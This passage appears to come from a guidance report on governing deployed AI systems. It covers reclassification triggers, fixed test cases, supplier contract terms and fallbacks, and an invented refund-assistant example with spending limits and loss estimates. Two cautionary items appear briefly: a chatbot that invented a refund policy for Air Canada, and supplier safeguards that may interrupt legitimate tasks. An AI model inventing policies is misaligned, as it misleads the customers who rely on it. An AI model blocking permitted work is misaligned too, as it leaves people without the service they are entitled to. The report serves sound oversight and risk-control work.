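| Costly in total, or hard to reverse | Medium | High |
| Serious harm to someone's health, rights or livelihood | High | Do not deploy |

Approval counts only if the person approving has the time, information and authority to say no. If someone approves 200 outputs an hour, they are not checking them, and the organisation should use the right-hand column.

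A system that only answers questions can still be costly. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

### Changes that force a new classification

The Federal Reserve's guidance allows banks to do little about an immaterial model beyond identifying it, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material. A deployer can write those conditions beside each rating and treat them as trigger points, with an owner and a deadline as in the template described earlier. At a minimum, it should reclassify a use after any of these changes:

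- The system gains a permission or a tool, such as the ability to send messages or change records.
- It gains access to more sensitive data.
- A new group starts using it, or existing users apply it to a new purpose.
- Another system or team starts relying on its output.
- The supplier changes the model, its safeguards or the terms of service.
- An incident or near miss contradicts an assumption behind the rating.
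- The number of cases doubles, either since the last review or in a single month.

Organisations can easily overlook that they have started relying on an output in a new way, because the AI system itself hasn't changed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic rather than a learned model, shows how much harm this can do. Its automated debt-recovery process treated estimates of people's average income as their exact income and raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. A model's rough score that might be harmless when a caseworker reads it as one clue among many could become dangerous once another program uses it to stop payments automatically.

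When a supplier changes a model without telling the deployer, nobody files a change record, so Iyer recommends using a change detector instead. A deployer could log the version that the supplier reports with each response, and run a few dozen fixed cases each day to see whether the answers shift. Iyer also assigns the detector an owner with the authority to freeze the system.

Iyer's reasoning is clear, but the results come from scoring modelled teams against a list of scenarios, not from observing real teams. A panel of three engineering managers recognised most of the scenarios. Iyer found that most of the least-covered failures had no owner, but this largely follows from the assumption that teams using agents have not assigned those owners. Iyer acknowledges this and shows that the gaps disappear from the model when the owners are added.

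A deployer needs a fixed review cycle as well as triggers. Xavier proposes quarterly or semiannual reviews for public bodies, covering incidents, near misses, model updates, dependence on suppliers and changes in how much a system does on its own. This proposal hasn't been tested in the field either. Quarterly reviews are safer for uses rated High, given the current pace of AI progress.

### Fixed test cases

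A deployer cannot repeat a developer's capability tests, but it can check whether a model still does the deployer's own work properly. The best test cases are past cases for which experienced staff have agreed on the right answer. The set should also include rare but damaging situations and attempts to trick the system. The organisation should keep these cases out of the model's instructions and reference documents. If it adds cases later, it should report their results separately so that scores on the original set remain comparable.

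An overall score can hide a serious change. In one of Aldridge and Krawciw's synthetic examples, a retrained fraud model still declined about 12.5% of transactions, but the rate of wrongful declines among legitimate customers rose from 11% to 25% in one group and fell to 5% in the other. Neither the overall decline rate nor the cost of missed fraud triggered an alarm. A deployer should therefore compare results across customer groups where the law allows.

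Someone who did not build the system should run the tests and decide whether it passes. That person should set the pass mark before seeing any results.

### Contract terms and a fallback

The contract should make supplier changes visible and give the deployer time to test them. Useful terms include:

- At least 30 days' notice before the supplier changes or retires a model, with a shorter period for urgent security fixes.
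- A fixed version that stays available while the deployer tests the next one.
- A version identifier with every response.
- Prompt notice of incidents that could affect the deployer's use.
- A list of data that must never reach the supplier. Aldridge and Krawciw would include card account numbers, government identity numbers and biometric data by default.
- Replay access, which lets the deployer rerun old cases on the version it used at the time.

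Replay access helps distinguish a change in the model from a change in the customers. In Aldridge and Krawciw's synthetic trading example, a monitor with replay access detected drift after 7 periods, compared with 55 for one without it.

A small customer may have to accept the supplier's standard terms, but it can still choose a supplier that offers fixed model versions, and it can rely more on its own daily checks and tighter permissions. An old version may lack security fixes and the supplier will eventually retire it, so staying on one is not a lasting solution.

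The organisation also needs a fallback, because a supplier can withdraw a model, suffer an outage or add safeguards that interrupt legitimate tasks, as OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might. The fallback could be the previous version, another supplier's model or staff who do the work by hand. A fallback model needs to pass the same test cases in advance, and staff need enough spare time and practice to take over.

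Switching back to the old version does not undo what a faulty version has already done, such as sending letters or paying money. The deployer needs a log of every action the system takes, and somebody with the authority to contact customers and correct the errors.

### An invented example: an assistant that gains the power to issue refunds

In this invented example, an online shop uses an assistant built on a supplier's model to answer customers' questions. The assistant can read order records, but staff decide every refund. In January, the support manager proposes letting the assistant issue refunds itself.

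| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Old classification | Medium: it answers customers without approval, but most mistakes are cheap to correct |
| New classification | High: it pays out money that the shop may not recover |
| Trigger | A new permission |
| Test set | 300 valid past requests, 300 invalid ones and 50 attempts to trick the assistant |
| Results | It paid 255 valid requests (85%), 9 invalid ones (3%) and none of the tricks, and passed the rest to staff |
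| Limits | $50 a refund and $2,000 a day in total |
| Decision | Approved with these limits on 18 January 2027 by the head of finance, who did not build the assistant |
| Next review | 19 April 2027, or after any listed change |

The assistant can pay a refund request or pass it to staff, but it cannot refuse one, so it cannot wrongly reject a valid claim.

The limits follow a design by Aldridge and Krawciw, who recommend a ceiling on each action, a ceiling on the total over a period, and human approval for anything larger. They prefer this to relying only on the model's confidence, because a model can be confident and wrong. The assistant would pay about $900 in refunds on a normal day. If the day's total reaches $2,000, the assistant stops paying refunds until someone has investigated.

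To estimate the expected loss, the shop starts from its own records. It receives 2,000 refund requests a month, of which 200 are invalid. Among the invalid requests, 140 are for $50 or less and average $25, and the other 60 average $150. The overall average is $62.50. Staff wrongly pay 2% of invalid requests, so the monthly loss before the change is

200 × 0.02 × $62.50 = $250

With the limits in place, the assistant sees only the 140 small invalid requests, and its mistakes cost

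140 × 0.03 × $25 = $105

Staff still decide everything that the assistant does not pay, and their own mistakes cost $248.

The shop also has to allow for a rare but much larger failure, in which a supplier's update or a trick that spreads online might make the assistant pay almost any refund request. The shop guesses that this has a 2% chance of happening in any month. Without limits, 500 false claims of $150 over a weekend would cost $75,000. With limits, a sudden wave of false claims would stop at the daily ceiling of $2,000. A slower wave could stay just under the ceiling until the weekly check, and would cost at most 7 × $2,000 = $14,000. More than half of the refunds would then be false, so the 50 random refunds that finance staff read in the check would almost certainly reveal the problem.

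| Expected monthly loss | Before | After, without limits | After, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff mistakes | $250 | $243 | $248 |
| Assistant's mistakes | $0 | $375 | $105 |
| Rare large failure | $0 | $1,500 | $280 |
| Total | $250 | $2,118 | $633 |

With limits, the assistant would settle about 1,075 requests a month. If each request takes staff six minutes and their time costs $30 an hour, the shop saves about $3,225 a month. Subtracting the extra expected loss of $383 leaves a net gain of about $2,840.

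Without limits, the assistant would settle more requests and save about $4,610, for a net gain of about $2,740. The two options are almost equal, and the version without limits would look better if the chance of a large failure were 1% instead of 2%. The shop's 650 test cases cannot show which figure is right. The head of finance chooses the limits because the shop could survive losing $14,000 but not $75,000.

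The shop also decides in advance that after a supplier update it will rerun the test set, and that it will remove the assistant's permission to issue refunds if the assistant pays more than 15 of the 300 invalid requests. If the true error rate were still 3%, this would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

In March, the supplier announces a new version. The shop tests it and finds 21 wrong payments, a rate of 7%. At that rate, routine mistakes would cost only $245 a month. But the new version makes payments more readily, and nobody at the shop knows why, so the estimated 2% chance of a large failure may no longer be accurate. The shop stays on the old version while it investigates. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the investigation ends, the shop will remove the assistant's permission to issue refunds, and staff will have to handle about 36 more requests a day, or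 3.6 hours of work.

The larger test set made the shop less likely to miss an increase in wrong payments. With 100 invalid cases and an alarm at seven wrong payments, it would miss a rise from 3% to 7% about 45% of the time. With 300 cases and its actual rule, it would miss that rise about 11% of the time.

### What a small organisation can leave out

Bank regulators do not expect small banks to have the same controls as large ones. In 2025, the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. A small organisation outside banking can similarly do without a risk committee, a validation team, replay access, a contract with a second supplier, and loss estimates for uses rated Low or Medium. It also needs no formal internal audit, as long as somebody outside the project occasionally checks that the limits and logs work.

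It still needs the list of uses, with a named owner for each. For any system that acts without approval, it also needs:

- permissions no wider than the task requires;
- a log of what the system did;
- a way to switch it off that more than one person knows how to use;
- test cases to rerun after each change;
- approval by someone other than the person who built it.

In a two-person business, the other person can give the approval. Someone who works alone could ask an accountant or another outsider to check the limits before the system starts handling money.

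A small test set is acceptable if the permissions are tight enough. A model that handles 30 cases without a mistake could still have a true error rate of about 10%. An organisation that has time to test only 30 cases should therefore restrict permissions so that it could tolerate one case in ten going wrong. If it could not tolerate that error rate, a person should approve each action.
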